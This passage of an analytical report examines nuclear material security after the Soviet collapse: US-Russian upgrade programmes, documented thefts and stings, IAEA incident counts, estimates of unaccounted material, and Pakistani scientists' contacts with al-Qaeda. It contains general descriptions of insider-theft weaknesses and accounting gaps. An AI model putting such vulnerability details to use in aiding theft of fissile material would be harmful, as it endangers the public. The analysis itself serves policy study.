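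The clearest success in securing nuclear material came in Kazakhstan in November 1994. The Ulba plant, whose workers had smuggled low-enriched uranium to Russia by bus, also held about 600 kilograms of HEU left over from making Soviet submarine fuel. The Kazakh government told the US government about the HEU, and an American team repacked it and flew it to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in a secret operation called Project Sapphire. Kazakhstan received cash and aid worth roughly 25 million dollars. At 90 percent enrichment, 600 kilograms would contain 540 kilograms of uranium-235, or nearly 22 significant quantities. That is about seventy times the uranium-235 in all the better-supported thefts of 1991 to 2001 combined.

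Kazakhstan was an easy case, though, because it had one large stock, which its government did not want to keep. Russia had material at some forty sites and intended to keep most of it.

### Upgrades at Russian sites

In Russia the Americans therefore paid mainly for better guarding. Fences, sensors and barriers detect outsiders and slow them down. Vaults, access controls and radiation monitors at exits are more useful against theft by employees, and accounts based on measurements of the material should reveal any loss the other measures miss. Dmitry Kovchegin, a Russian consultant who had worked on these projects, also lists training for guards, new regulations, safer transport and a national database of nuclear material in a review published by the Stimson Center. A separate programme, the International Science and Technology Center, paid weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that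 they had less reason to sell what they knew.

*Nuclear security in Russia* (Bunn and Kovchegin, 2017) reports that the joint work covered about 210 buildings and 97 warhead storage areas, a large share of the total but not all. Progress was slow until Presidents Bush and Putin agreed at Bratislava in February 2005 to speed it up. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, had to report to Congress on Russian nuclear security every year. Its *Annual Report to Congress* (2006) gave 2008 as the target for finishing the main upgrades, and the 2011 report confirmed that the work agreed at Bratislava was complete. The US nuclear security agency announced that it had helped to secure 50 Russian naval sites (DefenceTalk).

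In 2006 the work was furthest along at civilian institutes and naval sites, the kinds of places where most of the known thefts had occurred. Americans found it much harder to get into Russia's weapons complex, which held far more material, because Russian counterintelligence did not want them near it. Russia never admitted them to the plants that temporarily store warheads after assembly or before dismantling, so those sites got no American help with security.

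By 2017 Russian sites generally had modern fences, detectors and vaults, and staff received reasonable wages on time. Bunn and Kovchegin thought some Russian practices were arguably better than American ones, such as testing security without notice and placing government agents among the staff.

The remaining weaknesses mostly concerned insiders. At some sites, American experts had found window gratings that an employee could open from the inside without setting off an alarm. Russian rules required two people to enter certain areas together but did not require them to stay within sight of each other. Someone like Smirnov, who stole HEU from Luch a little at a time, might still succeed if a colleague failed to watch him.

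Accounting had also improved less than the fences. Russia had formally adopted measurement-based accounts, but by about 2021 some of its material had still never been physically measured, especially old stocks at small research institutes. Kovchegin also found that sites were slow to adopt trend analysis, the obvious way to detect a theft like Smirnov's. Each month's gap in the books may fall within the permitted loss, but a plant that adds up the gaps can notice a persistent loss. If monthly measurement errors are random and independent, their combined standard error grows with the square root of the number of months, while the total stolen in a steady theft grows in proportion to the number of months. A thief who takes one standard error's worth of material each month cannot be detected from any single month's figures. After nine months he has taken nine times that amount, while the combined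 standard error has only tripled. The method works only if the plant already knows its normal processing losses.

### Buying the uranium and emptying the reactors

The largest remedy was a 1993 agreement, expected to be worth about 12 billion dollars, under which the United States bought uranium from dismantled Russian warheads. Russia down-blended the HEU, mixing it with uranium containing little uranium-235, and sold the result as fuel for power stations. Turning the fuel back into bomb material would require enriching it again, which is beyond any terrorist group. The United States recovered most of the cost by selling the fuel to American power companies, which needed fuel anyway.

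The last deliveries came in 2013. By then the deal had disposed of 500 tonnes of HEU and cut Russia's stock from about 1,200 tonnes to 700. If the 500 tonnes were all enriched to 90 percent, Russia had turned 18,000 significant quantities into reactor fuel.

The effect on the risk of theft is harder to judge. The uranium came from warheads, while the known thefts had been from less protected stocks. Down-blending also meant processing an average of about 25 tonnes of HEU a year in bulk, which Bunn and Kovchegin regard as the activity with the greatest risk of covert insider theft. So the purchase may have made small thefts more likely while it lasted, but it permanently removed a large amount of material that could have been stolen. Russia offset some of that reduction when it resumed making HEU in 2012, after a break of more than twenty years.

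Efforts to dispose of plutonium were less successful. In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of at least 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, but Russia suspended its participation in 2016 before any substantial amount had been disposed of. Russia shut its last reactor for making weapons plutonium in 2010, but its stockpile of separated civilian plutonium had reached 56.5 tonnes by 2018 and was growing by one or two tonnes a year, equivalent to 125 to 250 significant quantities.

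Research reactors held less material but were harder to guard. The Soviet Union had supplied reactors running on HEU to institutes in other countries. Under a joint programme, engineers converted such reactors to low-enriched fuel and sent the HEU back to Russia. This work and similar efforts elsewhere help to explain why far fewer states have weapons-grade material in civilian stocks than during the Cold War. From the weak-link point of view this is a gain, provided that Russia guards the returned fuel better than the institutes did. But the programme concentrated on reactors outside Russia, which still had dozens of its own research reactors running on HEU.

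### Why known thefts fell

American officials and experts often credit this assistance with ending the crisis. The best public test of that claim is a list of cases that governments confirmed to the IAEA between 1993 and 2007, which Bunn reprints. The table below groups the cases by date of seizure or discovery and leaves out three accidental losses. The amounts for 2008 to 2011 come from two later cases that Bunn adds.

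| Years | Confirmed cases | HEU and plutonium | Milestones in the assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–1995 | 10 | 7.9 kg | HEU purchase agreed; Project Sapphire; last warheads leave Kazakhstan |
| 1996–1998 | 0 | None | Last warheads leave Ukraine and Belarus |
| 1999–2001 | 3 | 11 g | Site work continues |
| 2002–2007 | 2 | 250 g | Bratislava agreement |
| 2008–2011 | 2 (list discontinued) | 22 g | Bratislava upgrades completed |

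The choice of cases on the list cannot explain so steep a fall. The list includes the disputed St Petersburg case of 1994 and omits the 920 grams seized at Batumi in 2000. Removing the St Petersburg case and adding the Batumi one makes the fall as small as possible, and the amount seized per year still drops by more than nine-tenths after 1995.

Security upgrades cannot explain most of the initial fall in thefts, because seizures stopped in mid-1995, about a decade before the Bratislava agreement, and guarding at some sites was still poor in 1998. The upgrades may have kept thefts low later.

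Economic recovery, like the upgrades, better explains why thefts did not return than why they fell. Smirnov stole because inflation frightened him, and a worker paid decently and on time has less reason to steal. But the Russian economy recovered only after the rouble collapsed in 1998, three years after seizures had stopped.

Stronger security services might have made the difference earlier. If the FSB's account of the 1998 Chelyabinsk case is true, the agency caught a group of employees whom a fence would not have stopped. Agents on the staff may also deter people from attempting theft. Bunn and Kovchegin call this effect difficult to quantify, and there is no public data series on arrests or informants to compare with the seizures.

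A lack of customers fits the timing better, though this is conjecture. By mid-1995 police in Germany, the Czech Republic and Russia had caught sellers in well-publicised cases, so a newspaper reader who was tempted, as Smirnov had been, would by then have read about arrests. Police stings also produced some of the 1994 peak. This explanation does not depend on new fences or higher wages.

The least comforting explanation for the decline is that thieves got better at hiding. In 2006 ODNI listed this as a possible reason, alongside American assistance and a real fall in smuggling, and did not choose between them. It thought undetected smuggling was likely, and by 2011 it stated outright that some had occurred. It also doubted that Russia had recovered all the stolen material. An Armenian citizen arrested in Georgia in 2003 with about 170 grams of HEU was later implicated as the supplier of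 18 grams seized there in 2010. The later case looks more like a sale from an old stock than a new theft, which would also mean that material can stay hidden for years.

Bunn suggested having a small US intelligence team try to buy enough material for a bomb, since terrorists would probably fail if the team did. Seizure records cannot replace such a test because they include only the material police caught. Assistance helped to clear strategic warheads from three countries, removed a large stock of nuclear material from Kazakhstan and turned 500 tonnes of HEU into fuel. At the Russian sites, it probably helped to prevent a second wave of thefts, but the first had largely ended before most of the repairs were made.

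### Complacency as the lasting problem

Bunn thinks complacency, more than political turmoil, is the main cause of weak nuclear security. In his account, security stays much the same for years because managers believe that nobody will attack and that existing measures are good enough. An incident then forces an improvement, and then standards start to slip again.

His main evidence comes from the United States, where neither the economy nor the state was collapsing. In the 1950s and 1960s its Atomic Energy Commission set no rules for how private companies should protect weapons-usable material, assuming they would protect anything so valuable. In 1960 a congressional team visiting a base in Europe found that the only sign of American control over nuclear-armed aircraft with foreign pilots was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. This finding led to the first electronic locks on the weapons.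 The 1972 Munich Olympics attack prompted stricter rules for nuclear material the following year. In the 1980s a review team found so many weaknesses that the Department of Energy spent about 1.5 billion dollars on repairs, but within a few years budgets were falling and the department's own security managers were warning of danger.

Companies and site operators resisted each improvement. Bunn noticed that their satisfaction with their security seemed unrelated to how good it was. He drew some hope from congressional investigations and realistic tests, which had at times produced reforms without a disaster happening first. If he is right, improvements at Russian sites would decay once the Americans stopped asking about them.

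Poverty clearly mattered more in Russia in the 1990s than this theory allows, since unpaid guards did not desert their posts out of complacency. But poverty doesn't explain why Luch still had unmarked containers two years after Smirnov's arrest, when labels would have cost almost nothing. Russian officials also often denied that there was anything to fix, and officials who believe that have little reason to spend money on catching insiders. The defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, said in 2004 that Russia had never lost a gram of plutonium or uranium. The head of the nuclear agency, Rumyantsev, admitted in 2002 that material had gone missing and said that all of it had come back, then said in 2005 that there had been no thefts.

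### The end of cooperation

Russia suspended most of the joint work in December 2014. The United States had already suspended cooperation on nuclear energy after Russia's actions in Ukraine, but Bunn and Kovchegin give other causes. Russian officials disliked having Americans at sensitive sites and resented being seen as a weak country that needed help looking after its own material, and by then Russia was rich enough to refuse that help. The return of HEU from third countries and talks between regulators continued, and Norway, Italy and Japan kept up smaller projects.

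For several years afterwards, Bunn's prediction of decay looked at best half right. Kovchegin estimated that Russia was spending at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year on nuclear security. The US Department of Energy had been spending about $1.8 billion a year in the early 2010s, but the two sums are hard to compare because wages in Russia are lower. Kovchegin also found that sites kept replacing old equipment, and that the government was revising regulations and screening guards for drug use and physical and mental health problems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Upgrades Western Nuclear Weapons Storage Sites* describes satellite photographs showing a new security fence and guard post at a warhead store near Tver, where work began in late 2017.

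Human weaknesses were harder to fix. In 2017 investigators found that a site manager had accepted and paid for a new perimeter that failed many critical requirements. In 2018 the authorities detained employees of the weapons laboratory in Sarov, formerly Arzamas-16, for connecting its supercomputer to the internet to mine cryptocurrency. Rosatom, the state corporation that took over from Minatom, gave nuclear security half a page in its 149-page annual report for 2019. Bunn and Kovchegin add that guards' combat exercises were mostly for training and seldom tested whether an intelligent attacker could win. Russia, then, was still buying equipment but giving less attention to corrupt or careless employees. Complacency would probably weaken efforts against this insider threat first, since many officials doubted that anyone in modern Russia would try to steal nuclear material.

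### Russian security since the 2022 invasion

The full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 brought a conventional war close to some of the warheads. Vandenbroeck reproduces an account, apparently by a veteran of the American programme, that puts the Belgorod storage site less than 30 miles from the Ukrainian border. According to the account, every warhead store had three layers of fencing and electronic sensors, but these upgrades were not designed to stop an army. The account is second-hand, but the point about design is plausible because the programme's purpose was to stop thieves and terrorists.

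In June 2023 the Wagner mercenary group mutinied and marched on Moscow, but its leader called off the march. Wagner fighters allegedly approached the Voronezh-45 nuclear site, according to an opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2023), which also notes that past attempts to seize nuclear weapons in French Algeria, China and Pakistan had failed. The Japan Times' *Russia mercenary threat revives concern over nuclear arsenal security* (2023) quotes that year's US threat assessment, in which intelligence agencies still called the security of Russian nuclear material a concern, despite improvements since the 1990s.

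Russia also began to reverse part of the consolidation of the 1990s. The Japan Times (2024) found a triple fence, a new checkpoint and air defences at a depot in Belarus that could house nuclear warheads. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) also describes work on a nuclear storage site in Belarus, and puts the Russian stockpile at about 4,400 warheads. Storing warheads in Belarus, 30 years after the last Soviet ones left, would mean guarding another site and protecting the warheads in transit.

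Russia and the United States founded the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism in 2006. This diplomatic partnership grew to 89 member countries, but it also stopped work after the invasion. The United States and Romania set up a replacement, which Russia did not join (NTI, 2026).

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, publishes a Nuclear Security Index that ranks countries based largely on published rules and national conditions. Among countries with weapons-usable material, NTI (2023) ranked Russia eighteenth, with 53 points out of 100, three fewer than in 2020. Russia scored 90 for control and accounting, 64 for preventing insider threats and zero for corruption. The high accounting score is compatible with the unmeasured stocks Kovchegin describes if Russia's practice falls short of its rules.

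In the September 2026 edition, NTI (2026) reports a "dramatic deterioration" in nuclear security conditions in both Russia and the United States, which together hold 79 percent of the world's weapons-usable material. The American decline was the largest for any country between editions, mainly because the US nuclear regulator had lost much of its independence. NTI attributes Russia's decline chiefly to the suspension of international cooperation and the production of more weapons-usable material. Both are good reasons to worry, but neither is direct evidence that Russia's locks, guards or material accounting have got worse.

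Hardly anyone outside Russia could now make such an observation. Until 2014, joint teams visited sites and reported on them at professional meetings. Bunn and Kovchegin wrote in 2017 that the outside world knew much less than before. Around 2021, Kovchegin argued that more information was public than ever, because Russia published regulations and purchasing records. These claims can both be true, because the published records show only what the rules require and what a site has bought. Satellites can photograph a site's fence, but outsiders can't see whether two workers stay in sight of each other, whether alarms work, what guards do at night, or whether the material in a vault matches the books.

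Official statements are a poor substitute. A Russian official reported that terrorists had scouted warhead stores, but in 2007 his successor, a general, said they had only been people picking mushrooms. The IAEA stopped publishing its detailed list of HEU and plutonium cases after 2008. Even in 2011, while American teams were still working in Russia, ODNI lacked information on the extent of recent thefts. If someone repeated Smirnov's theft today, outsiders would probably learn of it only if the thief was caught and Russia disclosed it, or if the uranium turned up abroad.

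## Who tried to buy, and whether anything reached them

Uranium stolen from a Russian plant did not necessarily reach anyone who wanted a weapon. Smirnov, who stole uranium from Luch, did it to buy a refrigerator. The fear of 1991 would come true only if stolen material passed from the thief and his broker to a hostile user, and there is much less evidence about that last step than about theft.

### Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda

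The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin nerve gas in March 1995, looked for weapons to buy in Russia in the early 1990s. It claimed tens of thousands of Russian followers and cultivated officials in Moscow. Kiyohide Hayakawa, who handled much of its buying there, asked in his notebooks what a nuclear warhead would cost. Nobody has established whether he was recording talks with a seller or only an ambition, and no investigation found that the cult obtained a warhead or weapons-usable material. As far as anyone knows, Aum never met Smirnov or the naval thieves, who had uranium but no buyers, although it was rich and was in Russia during the same years.

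The most detailed account of an al-Qaeda attempt to buy uranium comes from Jamal al-Fadl, a defector who testified in a New York court in 2001. He said he helped arrange a deal in Sudan around 1993 for a cylinder of supposedly South African uranium, priced at $1.5 million. He saw the cylinder but never learned whether the group bought it. Lee (2006), in *Reappraising Nuclear Security Strategy*, reports that al-Qaeda is generally believed to have looked for HEU in Africa, western Europe and the former Soviet Union from the early 1990s, apparently without success.

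In November 1998, a Paris-based Arabic newspaper reported the largest alleged deal, in which al-Qaeda had agreed to buy 20 tactical nuclear weapons from the "Chechen mafia" for 30 million dollars and two tons of Afghan opium. Lee notes that most observers doubt that the deal took place or that the Chechens had such weapons to sell. But Michael Scheuer, who once headed the CIA's unit on Osama bin Laden, thought the report had "the ring of plausibility". Al-Qaeda had extensive contacts with Chechen fighters and could well have asked them about nuclear weapons, but that doesn't show it received any. The price was also oddly low. Excluding the opium, it was 1.5 million dollars a warhead, less than half of what smugglers in Moldova later wanted for one kilogram of uranium.

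Such stories multiplied after September 2001. Potter and Sokova found that few contained much concrete or corroborated information, and that journalists had begun to recast old smuggling cases as possible sales to terrorists. In June 2002 Valter Kashiya, the Sukhumi official who kept revising his figures, warned that the institute's missing HEU might have gone to terrorists or to Iraq. Nobody has produced evidence of either, but the uranium is still missing and could have reached a buyer.

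A case from outside the former Soviet Union looks more professional. According to American and Italian media reports that Potter and Sokova cite, an Italian organised crime group tried in 1998 to sell research reactor fuel to a Middle Eastern state or a terrorist organisation. Thieves had taken the US-origin fuel from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It was enriched to 19.9 percent, just under the threshold for HEU. Al-Qaeda also had contacts with Pakistani nuclear scientists, who could offer knowledge but not uranium.

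### Scouting at warhead stores and Lebed's missing bombs

A group that wanted a finished weapon might try to seize one. Russian officials reported two scouting attempts on warhead stores, which a general later attributed to mushroom pickers. According to the 2004 annual report to Congress, part of a series that ODNI now issues, two Chechen sabotage groups also reportedly appeared at several major railway stations in the Moscow region, apparently interested in a special train for nuclear weapons. The report dates the scouting at the stores to 2001 in its summary and 2002 in its main text. If both passages refer to the same two attempts, 2001 must be right, because a Russian official had already described them in October of that year. Mushroom picking would not explain an interest in the train, but the groups' presence at stations is not strong evidence of a plot. None of these accounts describes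 an attempt to break in.

Alexander Lebed, a retired general who had briefly been secretary of Russia's Security Council, said in 1997 that the military could not account for many of its portable nuclear weapons, the so-called suitcase bombs. On American television he put the number at more than 100 out of about 250, and he gave other figures elsewhere. Lee reports that Russian, American and IAEA officials denied it. Yevgeny Adamov, a former minister of atomic energy, said in October 2002 that he had traced the history of every warhead ever produced and that nobody had stolen any.

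Russian denials are weak evidence on their own, because officials also denied thefts of nuclear material that had led to convictions in court. Conditions at the warhead stores were bad enough to make a theft imaginable. According to the 2002 report in ODNI's series, the military closed one store in 1997 because its workers were on hunger strike, and an anonymous officer said on Russian television in 2001 that alarms worked only half the time. Still, an inventory can settle whether any warheads are missing. Lebed's changing numbers look more like confusion over records than knowledge of a theft. Lee found no evidence that an intact weapon had ever gone missing, and added that the suitcase bombs, if they were missing, would not have been armed.

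### When the buyer is a policeman

In several of the known cases the buyer was an undercover agent, which makes the record hard to interpret. Lee argues that stings created "an artificial market". A smuggler who hears that someone in Munich will pay for plutonium goes looking for some, and may find an employee willing to steal it. The seizure is then counted as evidence of a nuclear black market, although the only buyer was a government agent. If this happened often, the mid-1990s peak in seizures partly reflects police offers to buy.

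How often the buyers were undercover agents is less clear than the literature suggests. Lee says that most of the episodes were stings, and Potter and Sokova write that undercover agents were the buyers in most cases from 1992 to 1995. Yet in their own list of ten cases from those years, they describe only three as stings: Landshut, Munich and the Moscow arrests of June 1995. Most of the others came to light by chance, through a tip, or because the owner noticed a loss. A safer claim is that when investigators in the 1990s could identify a buyer, he was usually working undercover for the state.

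Stings also did not cause every theft they exposed. The uranium in the Moscow case left the Elektrostal plant in May 1994, about a year before the security service arrested the sellers. But Zaitseva and Steinhausler note that some insiders acted at the request of other people, and in those cases a false buyer might have prompted the theft.

Stings can't create nuclear material, though. When a smuggler handed German police 363 grams of plutonium, someone with access to plutonium must have let it go, whoever the buyer was. Stings are therefore fair evidence that a weakly guarded holder leaks material, but almost no evidence of demand from terrorists. They tend to catch sellers who will deal with strangers. A thief with a trusted customer has no reason to answer an undercover officer's offer, so stings would find mostly amateurs even if there were professionals. Stings may also have helped keep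 the market small, because sellers who suspect that any stranger with money is a police officer will be wary of genuine buyers too.

### Georgia and Moldova, 2003 to 2011

Small seizures continued after 2001, and the most discussed were in Georgia and Moldova. In June 2003 Georgian authorities arrested a man trying to take about 170 grams of HEU across the border at Sadakhlo. In February 2006 they arrested a group in Tbilisi trying to sell 79.5 grams. In March 2010 Georgian agents seized about 18 grams, enriched to just under 90 percent, from smugglers who had come from Armenia. In June 2011 Moldovan authorities arrested six people who reportedly had 4.4 grams of weapons-grade uranium. The four lots add up to about 272 grams, or 1 percent of a significant quantity if all of it were enriched to 90 percent.

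The worry was that the sellers might still have more material. The smugglers of 2010 reportedly claimed that more was available. The Moldovan ring claimed to have access to nine kilograms, nearly a third of a significant quantity at 90 percent enrichment, and wanted $31 million for it. Moldovan officials said that members of the ring who were still free had one kilogram. Bunn considers the Moldovan case potentially the most serious in years because it appears to have involved a real buyer, who was also still at large.

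A genuine seller of nine kilograms would start by showing a few grams, and so would a swindler who had only those grams. According to IAEA (2019), there were signs in some cases that the seized material was a sample from a larger stock, but no such stock has publicly come to light since. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) gives 1994 as the agency's date for the last seizure of kilograms. That is slightly too early, because Bunn's list of confirmed cases includes 1.7 kilograms seized in June 1995. Russia's nuclear regulator also reported that the authorities had caught a man in Elektrostal in 2000 with 3.7 kilograms of 21 percent HEU. A Russian official, speaking anonymously, thought the uranium might have left its plant in the mid-1990s and the thief might have spent several years looking for a buyer.

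The asking prices also suggest that sellers were guessing, since things that people regularly buy and sell tend to have a going rate. The Moldovan ring wanted about 3,400 dollars a gram, while Smirnov would have settled for about 33 cents. Inflation and the poverty of Russia in 1992 explain only part of that ten-thousandfold gap.

### What intelligence agencies and the IAEA count

The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior US analysts, prepared annual reports on Russian nuclear security. In the February 2002 edition, now in ODNI's series, it wrote that undetected smuggling had occurred, but that it did not know how much. It repeated this judgement in the December 2004 edition, also in ODNI's series, but wrote that the authorities had eventually seized the material in every theft from a Russian institute that it knew about. The judgement therefore seems to be an inference from weak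 guarding and poor records, not from a known case in which material got away.

Potter and Sokova criticise the evidence in the Council's 2002 report, which listed four cases to show that Russian institutes had lost fissile material. Russia had recovered the uranium in two of them, the third involved four grams, and the fourth, the Chelyabinsk plot, was probably only an attempt. They think the cases may show theft but don't show a pattern of successful smuggling. The Council may have known more than it published, since Bunn says the US government regards a significant number of additional cases as confirmed at the classified level.

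Even so, the Council's conclusion is probably right. Police found both Smirnov and the Tengen plutonium by chance, so other thieves probably went undetected. But an undetected theft need not end in a sale, since the thief may still have the uranium or may have thrown it away.

The IAEA's database has a much larger total, which newspapers sometimes quote as if it measured the trade in bomb material. In March 2026 the agency reported 4,626 incidents from 1993 through 2025 in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside regulatory control. It judged that 359 of them were or were likely to be connected with trafficking or malicious use. The table below combines the breakdown of the 4,626 incidents that Nuclear Engineering International reported with the IAEA's 2019 count of cases involving HEU and plutonium. The 2019 count excludes smoke detectors and neutron sources, which contain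 little plutonium.

| IAEA group | All incidents to end of 2025 | HEU, to end of 2018 | Plutonium, to end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trafficking or malicious use, confirmed or likely | 359 | 12 | 2 |
| Intent unclear | 1,120 | 3 | 1 |
| Not connected, or unlikely to be | 3,147 | 18 | 1 |
| Total | 4,626 | 33 | 4 |

More than half of the HEU incidents were unrelated to smuggling, including some shipments of scrap metal contaminated with enriched uranium. By the end of 2019 the number of trafficking cases had grown to 290, still with 12 involving HEU and 2 involving plutonium, according to Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019*. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, says none of the three trafficking cases reported for 2024 involved either material. At least 14 of the 359 trafficking cases, or about 4 percent, therefore involved HEU or plutonium.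 The full number is probably not much higher, because incidents with nuclear material of any kind have declined over the long term.

Even the figure of 14 depends on how the IAEA classifies its cases. Under an older classification, it counted 18 confirmed trafficking incidents with HEU or plutonium from 1993 to 2004, more than it counts under the newer one for a period 14 years longer. The definitions in the IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* also class scams as trafficking, so a man selling harmless metal as uranium would count towards the 359. Smirnov's case isn't counted, because reporting is voluntary and Russia never reported it. The IAEA says the number of successful sales is unknown.

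### Estimating the unseen stock

Stanev and Fetter's *Estimating the Amount of Nuclear Weapon-usable Material Outside Government Control* is the most ambitious attempt to infer the total amount of loose material from seizures. They start with 21 publicly reported seizures between 1992 and 2015, which came to 19.72 kilograms, and ask what fraction of all the loose material this was. If the authorities have seized *r* kilograms and *x* kilograms remain outside their control, the fraction recovered is *r*/(*r* + *x*).

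Their first method assumes that every value of this fraction from zero to one is equally likely. With *r* rounded to 20, the probability that less than *X* kilograms remains outside is then *X*/(*X* + 20). This gives an even chance that less than 20 kilograms remains outside and a 75 percent chance that less than 60 does. The formula puts the 90 percent mark at 180 kilograms, although they print 120.

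They then use recovery rates from other black markets instead of assuming no knowledge of the rate. Police seize an estimated 6 to 16 percent of heroin and 24 to 43 percent of cocaine in the United States, and authorities recover 6 to 20 percent of stolen art. Rates roughly in this range raise the even-chance figure for loose nuclear material to between 65 and 95 kilograms.

A third method estimates the seizure rate from how much the number of seizures varies from year to year. Suppose smugglers make a fixed number of attempts each year and each has the same probability *q* of ending in a seizure. The variance of the yearly count divided by its mean should then equal 1 − *q*, so a steadier count implies better policing. There are too few seizures of HEU and plutonium to use this method, so Stanev and Fetter apply it to seizures of all radioactive material around the Black Sea. The mean is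 6.0 a year and the variance 8.1, which would make *q* negative. Leaving out 1994, an unusually busy year, gives a *q* of about 24 percent, and a correction for the extra variation gives about 15 percent.

Overall they estimate that 90 to 250 kilograms remain outside government control, enough for up to ten weapons, though they warn that the true figure could be well above or below this. More seriously, the second method has no measure of demand for smuggled plutonium. For cocaine, researchers can estimate how much the police miss because users answer surveys about their consumption. If smuggled plutonium has hardly any customers, much of the supposed stock may never have left the plants. Even if the full 250 kilograms were outside government control, the calculation would not show whether a terrorist group had any of it.

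### An amateur market or a hidden one

Potter and Sokova describe a dispute between people who think the "visible" market of clumsy sellers was most of the trade and pessimists who suspect an "invisible" market behind it. Nearly everything in the public record supports the first view. Thieves usually stole first and looked for a buyer later, and some hid their uranium for months or years. Zaitseva and Steinhausler found no hard evidence linking any of their 25 credible cases to a terrorist organisation or a hostile government. But a skilled trade would leave much the same record, because the police would still catch only the clumsy sellers.

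There is some direct evidence that skilled nuclear suppliers can stay hidden. Lee notes that Khan's network traded for years before it was exposed in 2004, and fears that corrupt officials could build a similar network for uranium in the former Soviet states. He adds that Russian nuclear workers gained more foreign contacts as their industry looked for exports. An older American case involves the possible theft of nuclear material. In the 1960s, hundreds of kilograms of HEU appeared to be missing from a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. Bunn doubts that anyone will ever know for sure what happened, but thinks the balance of evidence suggests that senior managers stole it for Israel. If he is right, this theft was more than ten times as large as all the seizures listed by Stanev and Fetter combined, and it happened in a country with no economic crisis.

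But the customers in both cases were governments. Lee observes that terrorists lack the official contacts and exchanges that a state can use as cover, and would probably have to work through a local criminal or ideological group with connections inside a plant. That would involve more people who might talk or turn out to be informers. So a hidden market could have existed and still done little for terrorists. For terrorist buyers, the amateur reading seems the better supported of the two, though the evidence is too weak to rule out the other.

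Laboratory work on seized material could help show whether it came from a few thefts or many. Four of the seizures of 1994 and 1995 probably came from a single batch, and the Georgian cases of 2003 and 2010 shared a suspected supplier. Repeated matches between uranium samples would suggest a few old thefts and little else, much as repeatedly catching the same tagged animals suggests a small population. The inference is weaker for uranium because police often make one seizure by following up another. A sample that matched no known theft would be more worrying, especially if the records of the plant it came from showed nothing missing.

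A full physical inventory at Russian plants might reveal large losses, but old records are so poor that a shortage could be either a theft or an old recording error. The test purchase that Bunn proposed would show whether a determined buyer can find enough material for a bomb, but because it would be another sting, it would reveal little about whether terrorists were buying. To learn that, investigators would need a buyer's own papers, a defector who had seen a delivery, or an arrested customer with money and a proven link to a group. Al-Fadl's testimony is the closest public evidence of this kind, but he didn't know how his deal ended. The police didn't catch the Moldovan buyer, who might have been able to tell them more.

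## Pakistan's scientists and the controls built around them, 1998 to 2006

Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapons in May 1998. In *Nuclear Security in Pakistan*, Feroz Hassan Khan recalls that until September 2001 "loose nukes" still referred to the former Soviet Union. Khan (not A.Q. Khan, who ran the supply network) is a retired brigadier and former director in the Strategic Plans Division (SPD), the military-led body that manages and guards Pakistan's nuclear programme. He therefore writes as an insider and a defender of the programme.

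Unlike the Soviet Union, Pakistan had not collapsed, and armed forces half a million strong looked after its weapons, so there was less reason to expect another Smirnov. The fear was instead that someone inside the nuclear establishment would help militants because he agreed with them.

Pakistan was badly placed to notice such a person. The Soviet Union had watched its nuclear workers closely, but Pakistan, in Feroz Khan's account, designed its security to keep out Indian bombers, foreign spies and reporters, and to let its scientists work undisturbed. Managers had no authority to question the scientists' motives, and no single office supervised the whole programme. A.Q. Khan used that freedom to trade with governments, and his exposure prompted much of the later reform, but the first to alarm the US government were two retired scientists who ran a charity.

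### Mahmood, Majeed and Ummah Tameer-e-Nau

*Pakistani Nuclear Scientists* (Albright and Higgins, 2002) gives the fullest account of Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood's case, drawing on press reports and documents that CNN found in Kabul. Mahmood studied nuclear engineering in Britain in the 1960s and made his name with a device for detecting heavy water leaks at a reactor near Karachi. He helped start Pakistan's uranium enrichment project before A.Q. Khan took it over. He later designed and ran the Khushab reactor, which started up in April 1998 and could make enough plutonium for two or three weapons a year.

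Mahmood openly called Pakistan's nuclear capability "the property of a whole Ummah", the worldwide Muslim community, and wanted Pakistan to make enough plutonium and enriched uranium to equip other Islamic countries. He told university audiences that the Taliban were a model for Pakistan. He also wrote that sunspots had influenced the French and Russian revolutions, and that djinn, spirits made of fire, might help solve the energy crisis.

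In March 1999 the president gave him one of the country's highest civilian awards. The same month Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), Pakistan's main intelligence agency, recommended moving him from Khushab to a desk job, and he left the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission soon afterwards. Press reports first said he had resigned in protest at plans to sign the nuclear test ban treaty. There is better evidence that the authorities pushed him out over his sympathies, because he told his interrogators about the transfer and later said in an interview that he "was dislodged from all projects".

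Less is known about Chaudiri Abdul Majeed, who retired in 2000 from the materials division of Pakistan's main nuclear research institute. He had reportedly trained at a plutonium plant in Belgium, and American broadcasters linked him to the laboratory that separated plutonium for Pakistan's weapons. Between them, the two men knew a good deal about making bomb material, but Pakistani officials said that neither had worked on the weapons themselves.

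In June 2000 they founded Ummah Tameer-e-Nau (UTN), a charity for Afghanistan whose board included retired officers and industrialists. The Mapping Militants Project's *Ummah Tamir-e-Nau* calls it a front for helping the Taliban and al-Qaeda. UTN also did real charity work. It had nearly finished a flour mill when the war began, and it raised money to buy 1,155 sheep and 631 cows for a religious festival. Its plans included mining uranium, coal, copper and lithium in Afghanistan. Every project needed the Taliban's approval. Albright and Higgins point out that this gave the Taliban, and indirectly al-Qaeda, a hold over the scientists, whatever their original motives were.

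### What they discussed with bin Laden

Al-Qaeda wanted this kind of help. A review by the journalist Peter Bergen, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, cites an internal memo written before September 2001 in which the group's weapons researcher asked whether "our Pakistani friends" could supply more information about nuclear weaponry. The memo is better evidence of demand than anything in the Russian smuggling cases, though the demand was for knowledge.

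The scientists admitted to Pakistani investigators that they had met Osama bin Laden. The investigators told the Washington Post that the talks lasted two or three days in August 2001 at a compound in Kabul. Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy, was there with two other al-Qaeda officials. Rediff (2008), reporting on a book about the affair, places the talks in Kandahar and says they ended inconclusively.

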